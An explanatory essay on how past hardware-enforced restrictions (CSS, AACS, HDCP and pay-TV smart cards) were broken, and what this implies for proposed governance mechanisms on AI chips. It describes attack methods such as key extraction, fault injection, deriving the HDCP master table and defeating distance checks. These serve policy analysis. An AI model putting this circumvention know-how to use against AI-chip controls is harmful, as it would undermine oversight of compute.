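# How Long Past Hardware Restrictions Lasted, and What They Show About Governing AI Chips

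## Restrictions aimed at a device's owner, and the argument from past breaks

A hardware-enforced restriction is a limit on what a device will do that its owner cannot lift through ordinary software settings. Manufacturers have put such limits into DVD players, game consoles, pay-television receivers, phones, graphics cards, tractors and printers, and governments have put them into nuclear weapons. The purposes have little in common. A film studio wants to stop copying, a console maker wants a fee on every game, and a head of state wants no warhead to work without an order. In every case, someone other than the holder decides what the device may do, and the limit has to keep working while the holder has physical control of the device.

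Researchers and policy analysts now propose similar limits for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Data centres usually install these chips by the thousand. Supporters and opponents of these proposals both cite the older restrictions as evidence.

Most computer security protects an owner against outsiders. A bank and its customers, for example, all want thieves kept out. Restrictions on owners lack that common interest. The novelist and campaigner Doctorow (2004), in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, explained the difference through digital rights management (DRM), the technology that enforces a publisher's terms on a digital copy. Textbook cryptography has a sender, a receiver and an attacker, but in DRM the receiver is also the attacker. A studio sells Bob an encrypted film, and Bob will only pay if his player can decrypt it, so the key has to be inside a player he owns.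 Encryption cannot hide that key from him, so keeping it secret depends on how the player is built.

Limits on AI chips may also have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier work on chip security mostly protected the user's secrets, whereas with these limits "the users themselves could be attackers".

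Owning a device makes it easier to attack. The owner can open the case, attach instruments to the circuit board, replace a ruined unit, and keep trying for years. A bank that notices an intruder can freeze the account the same day, but a manufacturer can't see what owners do to their devices, and its fixes reach a device only if the owner allows them.

### How a device checks its own software

A generic device has one main processor, a memory chip that stores its software, and a network connection. When the power comes on, the processor runs its boot ROM, a small program fixed in the silicon that not even the manufacturer can change afterwards. The boot ROM fetches the next program, the bootloader, from the memory chip. The bootloader is firmware, meaning low-level software that runs the hardware beneath the operating system. An owner with the right tools can overwrite it, so the boot ROM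 checks the bootloader before running it.

The check relies on a digital signature. The manufacturer keeps a secret number, the signing key, and puts a matching public key in every device. To approve a piece of software, the manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of it and combines the fingerprint with the signing key to produce the signature. The device uses the public key to confirm that the signature matches the software, but the owner can't use that key to make a new signature. If the owner changes a single character of the bootloader, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

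If the check succeeds, the bootloader runs and checks the core of the operating system in the same way, and the operating system can then check each application. This sequence is called secure boot. It is weakest at the beginning, because no earlier stage checks the boot ROM or the public key it relies on. All later checks depend on these two being correct, so together they are called the root of trust. A mistake in the boot ROM stays in every unit already sold.

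Secure boot checks software inside the device, whereas remote attestation sends a signed statement of the device's hardware and software to another party, which decides whether to trust it. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an architecture document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, illustrates this with the same three layers. The ROM records a measurement of the bootloader, which then records one of the operating system's core. No program can be allowed to alter the record that describes it, or a tampered bootloader could falsify its own. The device (the "attester") sends the signed records to a "verifier", which compares them with the values it expects. The verifier passes the result to a "relying party", such as a bank's server, which accepts or rejects the connection. In one of the document's examples, a manufacturer releases the key to a machine-learning model only after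 a successful attestation, to hide the model from attackers who may include the customer.

An owner who wants to defeat these checks usually looks for a way around the mathematics of the signature. If the manufacturer signed software that has a bug, the software passes every check and the owner can take control afterwards. Somebody may leak the signing key. The owner may also read a private key out of the chip and use it to sign false attestations from any computer. In fault injection, or glitching, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's voltage, clock or reset line to make the processor skip or corrupt an instruction. If that instruction was meant to halt the device after a failed check, unapproved software runs even though the program contains no error. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists voltage and laser glitching among the attacks that designers of limits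 on AI chips have to expect.

### When a restriction counts as broken

People who say that a restriction "lasted two years" may have any of four events in mind.

A private break happens when somebody defeats the restriction and keeps the method within a small group. Historians can rarely date these breaks, because intelligence services and pirates with a business to protect have reason to keep them secret.

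A restriction's first public break occurs when someone demonstrates defeating it or publishes enough for others to confirm the defeat. "Time to break" means the time from a product's release to its first public break, unless another endpoint is stated. A first public break can be of little practical use, since it may require laboratory equipment, a unit with old firmware, or several hundred attempts.

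A cheap, repeatable method exists once a person of ordinary skill can follow instructions, using affordable parts or none, and expect to succeed on most units.

Mass circumvention is the stage at which ordinary owners can and do defeat the restriction. It depends on demand, law and convenience as well as engineering, and some devices never reach it.

These events can be years apart or happen within a single day, as when somebody posts a leaked key that works in every unit. How the last one happens depends on what the restriction protects. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a paper written at Microsoft in the early 2000s by Biddle, England and colleagues, observed that breaking the protection on one player is enough to release a film, because the unprotected copy then spreads to people who have never broken any protection themselves. With a game console, each owner who wants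 to run unapproved software needs a console whose restrictions have been broken.

Estimates of how long DRM lasts are imprecise when they don't define what counts as a break. Doctorow told his audience that DRM systems are broken within minutes or days, and rarely last months. Biddle and colleagues, writing about much the same technology, said existing systems typically gave protection "for months to years". Neither specified which event they counted as the end of protection. Biddle and colleagues also cautioned that the content behind those systems had so far been of minimal interest and was available unprotected elsewhere. The systems may therefore have lasted partly because few people had much reason to break them.

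### One break for every device, or one for each

How quickly a public break becomes a cheap method depends largely on whether attackers have to repeat the work for each device. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) illustrates this with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and opening one lock doesn't open any others. A design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may let an attacker make a card that opens every door, and once the attacker publishes the software, anyone can do the same. An attack like this, which works cheaply on every device of a type once someone has found it, is called a class break. In a per-device attack, the attacker has to repeat the labour or pay for equipment again for each device.

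Biddle and colleagues made the same distinction under the name "break once, break everywhere". They expected attackers to subvert individual units of every system, in hardware or software, so they called a system weak if knowledge gained from one unit could be used to break the others, and strong if it could not.

If finding an attack costs *F* and applying it to each of *N* devices costs *c*, the attacker pays *F* + *cN* in total. In a class break, *c* is close to zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding the attack costs $1 million. If each application costs $10, opening 100,000 devices costs $2 million, or $20 each. If each application costs $5,000, the total is $501 million, and spreading the research cost over more devices hardly lowers the average.

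Designers can influence *c*. If every unit holds the same secret, an attacker may spend months extracting it from one chip and then open all the others without repeating that work, which is a class break. Giving each unit its own secret means that months of work open only one chip. But per-device work does not always stay slow. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that physically rebuilt individual consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres.

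### The argument from precedent

There are four main kinds of proposal for AI chips. In a location check, servers at known places send a chip a message and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance and could show, for instance, that it is not in China. An operating licence is a signed file that permits a certain amount of work, after which the chip slows down or stops until its holder obtains another licence. Usage reports would let a developer prove to a regulator how much computation a training run used. Limits on interconnection would cap the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, and therefore the size of the cluster. The enforcement features among these remain largely policy proposals, according to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), but the underlying techniques are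 old, which is why both supporters and critics cite consoles and copy protection. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, favours such mechanisms. Its *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) cites the iPhone, whose on-chip checks keep out unauthorised applications, and the trusted platform module, a security component that some PC games use against cheating. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer and a critic, calls the same combination of attestation and tamper detection "conceptually very similar" to DRM.

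The sceptical argument from this history has three premises:

1. Somebody has broken almost every restriction that manufacturers left in owners' hands.
2. A break, once somebody has found it, spreads cheaply.
3. Holders of AI chips would have at least as much skill and motive as the people who broke the earlier restrictions.

Therefore limits on AI chips would fail too.

Evidence that nearly every restriction gets broken goes back decades. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn examined smartcards, the cards with built-in processors used for pay-television and electronic purses, and concluded that attackers broke them "routinely". They also found a weakness in a device that a government signals agency had described as the most secure processor generally available. In a later textbook chapter, also called *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson covered equipment from cash machines to prepaid electricity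 meters and judged many of the devices on the market insecure. Biddle and colleagues reported that every copy-protection system for software deployed by the time they wrote had been broken. But they limited their general claim to goods that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous buyers, and excluded military and industrial secrets.

The usual source for the claim that breaks spread easily is Doctorow, who argued that the average person does not have to break DRM, because one expert can do it and others can find the result with a search engine. He was responding to the idea that DRM is a speed bump that only needs to slow down the average person. Schneier makes the same point about skill in his account of class breaks, where a person can use an attack without any of the ability it took to find it.

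Rohlf supplies the argument's premise about motive. CNAS had offered the iPhone's security hardware as an example that largely held up. Rohlf accepts this but doesn't think it carries over to export controls, because anyone trying to defeat one would invest far more than people trying to jailbreak a phone (remove the manufacturer's limit on which software it runs). A state could extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and could also go after the source code and the computers of the engineers who wrote it. Rohlf does not draw the argument's full conclusion. He writes that an implementation must be "near perfect" to have long-term value, but allows that defeating the limit could cost an attacker much more if a key had to be extracted from each chip separately.

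Supporters of hardware limits can accept much of this history and still argue that a limit that somebody eventually breaks may have worked, if it caused enough delay and added enough cost. Ansari's standard depends on the type of adversary. Against companies and well-funded private groups, getting round the limit has to cost more than obeying it. Against states, which can afford specialised laboratories, tampering has to leave evidence that an inspector can find. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

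On this view, delay is valuable because AI chips quickly become obsolete. O'Gara and colleagues assume that a chip has a working life of around three years, or that a new generation arrives every two. If each generation fixes the known flaws of the last, attackers have to start again, and a method found in the fourth year would unlock mostly obsolete hardware. Film studios were in a different position because their films did not become obsolete in this way.

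The two camps also disagree about how easily flaws can be fixed. A second CNAS paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), relies on expiring licences to get corrected firmware installed, since holders must install it before they can renew. Rohlf expects fixes to be harder to deliver than for ordinary software, because the adversary has the chip.

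## Secrets shared by millions of devices: DVD, Blu-ray and HDMI copy protection

A film studio presses millions of identical discs, and each one has to play on every licensed player, including players bought years earlier and never connected to a network. Every player therefore has to contain a secret that can unlock every disc. An attacker can take the secret from whichever player hides it worst. Better protection in the other players doesn't help, because that secret unlocks the same discs.

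The film and electronics industries built three systems that had versions of this problem. CSS encrypts DVDs, AACS encrypts the HD DVD and Blu-ray discs that followed, and HDCP encrypts the picture on the cable between a player and a screen.

### CSS and the 40-bit key

The Content Scramble System (CSS) dates from around 1996, according to Wikipedia's *Content Scramble System*. Its specification was confidential, but *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) described it from anonymously posted source code. CSS uses three layers of keys. A title key decrypts the film, and a disc key decrypts the title key, which is stored on the disc in encrypted form. The disc also holds 409 copies of the disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. Every player contains a few player keys and tries them until one correctly decrypts a copy of the disc key. The player checks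 the result against a value on the disc that was computed from the disc key.

In principle, the 409 copies let studios revoke a leaked player key by leaving its copy off new discs, while other keys kept working. But CSS had only a few distinct player identities, and large numbers of players shared each one. *Next-Gen DVD Encryption*, a post from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, pointed out that revoking one identity would have stopped many honest customers' players from working with new discs.

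The keys were also only 40 bits long, which allows 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. The designers chose that length to comply with American export rules, which were meant to keep exported encryption breakable. Stevenson had heard by email that people had already found keys by trying every value.

The cipher was weaker still. It added together the output of two simple circuits, one started from 16 bits of the key and the other from 24. Someone who guessed the state of the smaller circuit could calculate the state of the larger one, without having to try every combination of the two. Stevenson's attack recovered a disc key from the check value alone in about 34 million (2²⁵) steps, which took a 450 MHz home computer less than 18 seconds. The attack needed no player key, so hiding the player keys perfectly would not have prevented it.

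By then, a program that decrypted DVDs was already public. Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old, had released it in late October 1999 under the name DeCSS. *Cryptography in Home Entertainment* traces the effort to the lack of a DVD player for Linux, whose developers could not get a licence, and reports that Johansen acknowledged getting most of the code from anonymous contacts. A commenter on the Princeton post recalled that the keys had sat in a software player called Xing "waiting to be published".

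CSS lasted about three years. The first public break was a free program, so people had a cheap, repeatable method almost immediately. Within weeks, *DVD Encryption Broken* (Schneier, 1999) described freeware that let people play, edit and copy DVDs without restriction.

### How AACS excludes a single player

The designers of the Advanced Access Content System, or AACS, expected some players to leak their keys. They used standard ciphers and published the specification. They also provided about two billion (2³¹) player identities, so that withdrawing one would affect a single player or at most a few. The hard part was locking out one player without putting a separate encrypted key on the disc for each of the others.

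Cryptographers call this problem broadcast encryption. AACS took its solution from *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2002). "Stateless" means that the player keeps no information from one disc to the next, so each disc has to carry the current revocation data.

In a small example, eight players sit at the ends of a branching tree. The root divides into players 1–4 and players 5–8, each half divides into two pairs, and each pair divides into two players. The licensing body creates a key for every group that consists of all players under one branching point except those under a second point below it. Each player can compute the keys of the groups it belongs to, and no others.

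If player 3's keys leak, the studio encrypts the disc key once, for the group "all eight except player 3". If the keys of players 1 and 3 both leak, it needs three encrypted copies:

- one for players 1 and 2 except player 1, which leaves player 2;
- one for players 3 and 4 except player 3, which leaves player 4;
- one for all eight except players 1–4, which leaves players 5–8.

Players 1 and 3 belong to none of these groups, and pooling their keys does not help them.

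Excluding *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 encrypted copies, one for each group of remaining players. If the branches of two excluded players meet at a point with no other excluded player beneath it, at most two groups, one on each side, cover all the remaining players below that point. The whole branch can then count as a single excluded player. Each such merger uses at most two groups and lowers the number of excluded players by one. After *r* − 1 mergers, a single excluded branch is left, and one more group covers everyone outside it, for a total of at most 2(*r* − 1) + 1 = 2*r* − 1. In simulations with randomly chosen exclusions, Naor and colleagues needed only about 1.25*r* copies.

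The bound doesn't depend on how many players exist. Excluding 10,000 players out of two billion takes at most 19,999 copies, which at 16 bytes each come to about 320 kilobytes, a negligible part of a disc. A simpler scheme from the same paper, which allows only whole branches as groups, can need 31 copies to exclude one player out of two billion. In the better scheme, however, each player belongs to an enormous number of groups. The player stores a few hundred device keys and uses them to calculate the group keys, which AACS calls processing keys.

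Naor and colleagues' scheme protects the legal channel of distribution. It does not stop pirates who set up their own channel, a problem they left to other means.

### The leaks of 2007

The first attackers targeted software players on ordinary PCs, where they could watch the program run. Batori's *Full AACSess* reports that less than a year after AACS appeared, somebody demonstrated an unlicensed decryption tool that used keys taken from such a player. Schneier on Security's *More AACS Cracking* credits the early work to a forum user called muslix64, who extracted keys one disc at a time. In February 2007 another user, arnezami, published a processing key that opened every disc then on sale.

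The leaked key should not have opened so many discs. AACS divided its players into 512 branches, and every existing disc used the same 512 processing keys, one for each branch. Princeton CITP's *AACS*, part of a series of posts on the system, pointed out that the licensing body could have grouped players differently from disc to disc. An attacker would then have had to publish many keys, and each would have narrowed down which player they came from. Instead, the leak only narrowed the source to about 0.2% of possible players. AACS also allowed for variations in the film itself that would identify the player behind a pirated copy, but the Princeton researchers found no disc that used them.

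The published number, which begins "09 F9", spread across the web when the licensing body tried to remove it. Cindy Cohn, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explained that the body's letters to websites were based on treating the number as part of a technology for getting round copy protection, which American law restricts. The body did not claim copyright in the number.

Revocation took longer than sending takedown letters, because immediate blacklisting would have left paying customers with software that couldn't play new films. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) reported that the licensing body announced replacement versions of the affected players in April. New discs with new keys followed in May. TV Technology's *Hackers break new AACS patch in a single day* reported that someone posted a replacement key on the Princeton researchers' website one day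 after it was issued.

Key extraction then became a business. Peter Eckersley's slides for the December 2007 Chaos Computer Club (CCC) congress described SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold regularly updated decryption software. According to Eckersley, it was breaking the key blocks on new discs faster than the licensing body could update them. Later keys came from sources such as software updates and the firmware of the PlayStation 3, which also played Blu-ray discs.

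### What revocation achieved

Revocation never affected discs already sold, so its value depended on how much of a film's income was still to come when the new keys took effect. Princeton CITP modelled this as a contest between studios and an attacker. Most of the value of protecting a disc falls within its commercial lifetime, *L*, and the rest tails off afterwards. The attacker needs an average time *C* to compromise another player. If both sides play as well as possible, the studios keep roughly *C*/(*C* + *L*) of the income that unbreakable protection would have earned them.

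With a lifetime of twelve weeks and a new compromise every three weeks, the studios keep 20%. If each compromise takes a year, they keep 81%. The Princeton researchers guessed that *C* would be weeks and *L* months. One reader estimated *L* at two or three weeks, based on how quickly titles dropped off the DVD sales chart. If *C* were also about three weeks, the studios' share would rise to around half. Delay is therefore of much value only when breaks take a long time compared with the life of whatever the restriction protects. Eckersley's account of SlySoft suggests that AACS did not meet that condition by the end of 2007.

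The model favors the studios by assuming that using a compromised player always exposes it to blacklisting. In practice, the licensing body first has to learn which keys leaked. If an attacker runs a public service that unlocks discs on request, investigators can identify the keys behind it by sending it specially made disc headers. In the method Princeton CITP described, each header works for about half the remaining suspects, so about 31 tests are enough to pick out one player from two billion. Investigators can't run these tests on a pirate who decrypts films at home and publishes only the films.

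Revocation worked better against companies. If a manufacturer built unlicensed players with stolen keys, revoking those keys would stop the players from working with new discs, and customers would complain or go elsewhere. *Next-Gen DVD Encryption* had predicted before AACS reached the market that the system would control who could make players but have little effect on file sharing.

### HDCP and its master table

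Intel developed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP). In its first version, each device had its own secret numbers, but the authority calculated them all from one secret table using only addition.

The table has 40 rows and 40 columns. Each device receives a public selection of 20 columns, and the authority adds those columns together to produce the device's 40 private numbers. When a player and a television connect, they exchange their selections. Each adds up its own private numbers at the positions in the other's selection. Both get the same total, which is their shared key.

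A three-by-three table with invented numbers shows the principle:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Three devices with different selections then have these secrets:

| Device | Public selection | Private numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A | columns 1 and 2 | 7, 8, 5 |
| B | columns 1 and 3 | 3, 9, 7 |
| C | columns 2 and 3 | 6, 7, 10 |

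When A connects to B, it adds its first and third numbers, 7 + 5 = 12. B adds its first and second, 3 + 9 = 12. In symbols, if *S* is the table and *a* and *b* are the selections written as columns of ones and zeros, A computes *b* · *Sa* and B computes *a* · *Sb*. The two are equal because the table is symmetrical about its diagonal. (Real HDCP does not need this symmetry, since screens use the table with its rows and columns exchanged.)

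Now suppose an attacker has extracted the private numbers of all three devices. Adding A's numbers to B's and subtracting C's gives 4, 10, 2. Columns 2 and 3 cancel out, which leaves twice column 1, so column 1 is 2, 5, 1. Subtracting column 1 from A's numbers gives column 2, and subtracting it from B's gives column 3. The attacker now has the whole table and can calculate the secrets of any device, including devices that nobody has made yet.

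Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2001) that the full system fails in the same way. An attacker with 40 suitable sets of keys can calculate the table in seconds on a desktop computer. Forty sets chosen at random are suitable only about 30% of the time, but 50 almost always include 40 that are. An attacker could take the keys from devices or buy them, since the licence offered manufacturers 10,000 sets for $16,000. Revocation would not help, because whoever held the table could generate identities that were not on any blacklist.

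HDCP's designers had told Crosby and colleagues that it had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic switching circuits of a chip. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure alternative would need just under 30,000. According to Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), a leading processor of the time had tens of millions.

Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, found the weakness independently that summer. He told IT World Canada (2001) that an experienced person could recover the master key in about two weeks, but withheld the details because he feared prosecution in the United States. An Intel spokesman, quoted in Downes.ca's *Video Crypto Standard Cracked?* (2001), said none of the reported breaks had held up. The film industry kept HDCP in its plans for high-definition video.

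In September 2010 the complete table appeared on a public website, and Intel confirmed to Dark Reading that it was genuine (*Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*). News reports called it a leak, but fourteen years later the people responsible explained in *The Master Key* (segher and Wanda, 2024) that they had calculated it. They said they found fewer than ten sets of keys in firmware updates and got the rest from about 45 graphics cards, whose security processor had a flaw that exposed its secrets. They then returned the cards to the shop. To calculate the table from the keys, they used the linear algebra that Crosby and colleagues had described.

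HDCP's specification dates from February 2000, so the protection lasted less than two years if a published attack counts as a break, and more than ten if only a working master key does. The mathematics was public for the nine years in between, and the hardware the group eventually used was cheap. Lack of motive probably explains much of the delay. HDCP protects uncompressed video, and two hours of it in full high definition take up about a terabyte. Once AACS had failed, pirates could more easily copy the compressed film from the disc. Devices that removed HDCP were also on sale before 2010, according to a reposted Engadget article, *HDCP 'master key' supposedly released, unlocks HDTV copy protection permanently* (2010).

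Intel played down the publication, saying that anyone using the key would have to build it into silicon, which it called "difficult and costly", according to Gizmodo's *HDCP Master Key Is Real, But It Won't Do You Much Good*. Reprogrammable chips lowered that barrier. Bunnie Studios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* presented an open-source device that used the master key to overlay new images on protected video without decrypting it.

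### HDCP 2 and a check on distance

HDCP 2 replaced the additive scheme with standard public-key encryption. Each receiver has a certificate signed by the licensing body, so extracting keys from many receivers no longer reveals a master secret. The designers also added a locality check to stop people from relaying a film over the internet to a distant screen. The transmitter sends a random challenge, and the receiver must return the correct answer within seven milliseconds. The location checks proposed for AI chips also use response time to limit how far away a device can be.

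Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012), a cryptographer's analysis of version 2.1, found that an attacker could defeat the timing check without sending anything faster. Some receivers were too slow to compute the answer in time, so the designers had added a variant in which the receiver prepares it before the timing starts. The messages the two devices used to agree on a variant had no protection against tampering, so an attacker between them could make each device follow a different variant and take as long as necessary to fetch the answer. In the post's example, a transmitter in New York accepts a receiver in China as nearby. A separate flaw allowed someone posing as a transmitter to recover the secret from an earlier session. Martin Kaiser confirmed this second flaw on a Samsung television and a phone.

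The licensing body changed both parts of the protocol in version 2.2 within weeks of hearing about the flaws. The changes protected new devices, but older devices needed an update from their manufacturers.

### Extracted keys and available copies

Ultra-high-definition Blu-ray, introduced in 2015, uses a copy-protection system called AACS 2. The industry kept its specification secret and confined PC playback to a protected area of certain Intel processors. Batori demonstrated the first full public compromise of AACS 2 in December 2023, about eight years after the format's release.

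Streaming removes the constraint that made discs so hard to protect, because the devices are online. A streaming service can issue keys for each session and refuse a device whose keys have leaked, without waiting for new discs to be pressed. It can also limit what a less trusted device receives. Google's Widevine, one of the main streaming systems in 2026, distinguishes devices that decrypt video in protected hardware from those that do so in ordinary software, and services often reserve their highest resolutions for protected hardware. But the film still has to be decrypted in the customer's home, so the single-copy problem that Biddle and colleagues described remains.

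For that reason, the dates when keys leaked are a poor guide to when copies became available. *Next-Gen DVD Encryption* noted that pirates can record a player's output or get a film from someone involved in its production. Neither method requires a key. A leaked key may also lead to few copies. The HDCP master key that leaked in 2010 completely defeated the system's security, but Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* predicted that little would change for consumers and that mainstream manufacturers would keep taking licences. Those licences let the industry decide what features a player or television could have, and a company with a brand and a factory had good reason to comply with them even when the keys were on the web.

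## Replacing the lock after each break: pay-TV smart cards

Withdrawing a leaked AACS key protected only later releases, because a film studio can't change discs it has already sold. A satellite broadcaster transmits continuously, so it can change the keys for every viewer at once. Pay-TV companies also kept their main secrets on a cheap plastic card that they could replace by post. They expected pirates to break the card and planned to recover afterwards.

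### Conditional access

A satellite signal reaches every dish in its coverage area, whether or not the owner has paid. The broadcaster therefore scrambles the picture and uses a conditional access system to give the descrambling keys only to subscribers. Each key, called a control word, usually works for 5 to 10 seconds (Roelse, 2013, *A New Key Establishment Protocol and its Application in Pay-TV Systems*).

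Two kinds of message travel with the picture. Entitlement management messages change what a subscriber may watch, for instance after a missed payment. Entitlement control messages carry the control words in encrypted form. The set-top box passes both to a removable smart card. *Java Card for PayTv Application* (2013) describes a card that holds a service key. If the subscriber has paid for the channel, the card uses this key to decrypt the control word and sends it back to the box, which uses it to descramble the picture.

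The signal has no room to carry each control word encrypted separately for every subscriber, so all the cards entitled to a channel have to share a key. Anyone who extracts that key from one card can build others that work just as well.

Limited capacity also affected how operators cut people off. *Copyright and DRM*, another chapter of Anderson's textbook, estimates that early systems could send about ten control messages a second. At that rate, sending a message to each of five million subscribers would take almost six days. Operators therefore left cards working by default and sent messages to switch off customers who had stopped paying. Some hobbyists blocked those messages and kept watching after cancelling.

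Pay-TV systems kept their secrets in a card that cost a few dollars, while the expensive descrambling circuits were in a box that could stay in service for years.

### Cloned cards in Europe

The British satellite broadcaster Sky protected its analogue channels with VideoCrypt, which cut each line of the picture at a secret point and swapped the two pieces. Every 2.5 seconds, the subscriber's smart card computed a new control word from a broadcast message, using a secret function that was the same in every card. Pirates extracted the function and sold clones. Anderson reports that by mid-1995 these clones were costing Sky 5% of its revenue. Most came by post from sellers in Dublin, where the law did not yet forbid them. Hobbyists also wrote programs that let a PC replace the card.

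Pirates could clone a new card within months. Operators did not want to issue one more than once a year, because each replacement cost several dollars and a subscription usually brought in less than $20 a month. Between replacements, operators bought pirate cards, looked for any difference from the genuine ones, and broadcast messages that only a genuine card would answer correctly. Some messages contained small programs for the card to run, so a clone with even a slight difference in timing could produce a wrong control word. Anderson counts this among the more effective countermeasures. Kuhn, in *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, judged that such countermeasures worked for only a few days.

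On 31 October 1995 Sky switched to the secret method in its series 10 card, which included a custom-made chip, and the PC programs stopped working. Kuhn (2000) reported in *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7*, a guide to his own card-emulation program, that two commercial pirates had independently reconstructed the method but that it never became public. Specialists broke the series 11 and 12 cards too, and chose to keep quiet. More than four years after the switch, hobbyists still had no emulator for the newer cards.

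Anderson attributes the improvement partly to encryption built into the card's circuits, which left only a handful of laboratories able to copy the card. The industry hired many of those laboratories as consultants and took the main commercial pirates to court. An attack had not cost much. One pirate, Chris Cary, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer a Sky card, or $10.50 a card if he sold 10,000 copies.

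Kuhn expected pirates to reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they saw a million dollars of profit in it. He proposed limiting the damage by giving cards different combinations of keys. Suppose there are 300 keys in ten rows of 30, and each card holds one key from each row. If pirates open 20 cards, the chance that they have found any particular key is 1 − (29/30)²⁰, or about 49%. The operator can send new secrets using the other keys, and has to replace a genuine card only if the pirates have all ten of its keys. The chance of that is 0.49¹⁰, or about 0.08%. With ten million subscribers, the operator would replace roughly 8,000 cards instead of all of them.

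Eurocrypt, another European system, arranged its keys in a tree, as AACS later did. An operator could use fewer than fifty messages to exclude a leaked card and give new keys to ten million others.

### DirecTV and Black Sunday

DirecTV began broadcasting in the United States in 1994. Its H series cards came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999, and pirates learned to reprogram the cards to open every channel. Much of this reprogramming took place in Canada, where DirecTV had no licence to operate and selling hacked cards was legal. The US Department of Justice put the black-market price at $325 to $425 a card. Undercover government agents sold 3,577 pirate cards with DirecTV's cooperation, and in July 1999 the company disabled them by satellite.

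The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes the wider contest between DirecTV and the pirates, mainly from pirates' accounts. DirecTV could send software to the cards through the receivers. It first broadcast a program that looked for pirate code and damaged any card that had it. Pirates responded by making their cards read-only. DirecTV then sent a few bytes of data to all H cards and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them, so owners of hacked cards had to install the bytes or lose the picture. The expiring licences that CNAS proposes for AI chips would put similar pressure on anyone who refused an update.

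By November 2000 DirecTV had made 63 such updates. Pirates who studied the accumulated data realised that it formed a program that could disable their cards. On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV sent the command to run it. Pirates called the day Black Sunday. According to an analysis on a hacking site, the program wrote an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that can be written only once, so reprogramming could not remove it.

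Nobody published a reliable count of the cards it disabled. The Register reported thousands, while Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back* said more than 200,000 users were cut off, most of them in Canada. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* repeated an estimate that pirates lost 100,000 cards and 98% of their access. A pirate site quoted in Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* estimated that 75 to 80% of hacked cards were affected. DirecTV gave no figure but called it "by far our most successful effort".

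The signal reportedly did not affect pirates who used a PC in place of a card. Hacked versions of the next card, the HU series, were already on sale. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* found dozens of websites selling workarounds. A DirecTV spokesman told the Los Angeles Business Journal that such signals were "a short-term solution".

Two months passed between the last update and the command, which puzzled the pirates. Anderson's account of pirate economics suggests one possible reason. If the operator waits while one pirate gains customers and drives out competitors, switching off all of that pirate's cards at once damages the trade's reputation with far more buyers. But if the operator waits too long, the pirate may earn enough to become a lasting problem.

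### What a new card cost, and how long it lasted

Renewability is the ability to restore a restriction after a break without replacing the whole device. DirecTV had designed its service for this, and in April 2002 it began mailing its fourth generation of smart cards in eight years. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reported that DirecTV planned to mail more than 15 million cards within six months. Each card cost less than $10, but the company expected to spend "several tens of millions of dollars" in total, including postage, printing and customer support.

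Customers also had to cooperate. DirecTV ran focus groups on the mailing, set up a channel with instructions, and displayed reminders on the screen. Widescreen Review's *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards* (2002) reported that subscribers had three weeks to activate the new card. Those who ignored the card risked losing their service, and buyers of pirate cards were not sent one.

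Replacing a hacked card works only when the operator stops serving the old cards. Hacked H cards still opened every channel in January 2001, about two years after DirecTV had stopped shipping that series with new receivers. Pirates had also hacked DirecTV's new design, the HU card, by then, so it kept pirate versions off the market for at most about two years.

EchoStar, DirecTV's main satellite competitor, took longer to replace its cards. From 1996 to 2002 it built up a reserve to pay for the replacement, according to Multichannel News' *EchoStar Holds 4Q Nos. Due to SEC Talks*. In December 2000 someone posted a method online for reverse-engineering its card. Yet EchoStar had still not finished replacing its older cards when it filed its *Form 10-K* for 2004, its annual report to investors. It finished in the last quarter of 2005.

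In March 2006 EchoStar told investors that thieves had compromised its encryption. Its supplier, Kudelski, replied that the attack affected only cards from 2003 or earlier. EchoStar said it had replaced most of its older generation of cards, but Kudelski's finance chief said more than half of EchoStar's cards were still older versions, an inconsistency Forrester noted when reporting the exchange for TVBEurope. If Kudelski was right about the attack, the newer design had not been broken, but too many old cards remained in use.

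Some systems lasted much longer. At the Chaos Computer Club's congress in 2016, the Canadian hacker Gerlinsky explained how he had broken a North American cable and satellite system in use since the late 1990s. The host said that nobody had broken it before. If so, it lasted nearly twenty years. But specialists may break a system without telling anyone, as Sky's later cards showed.

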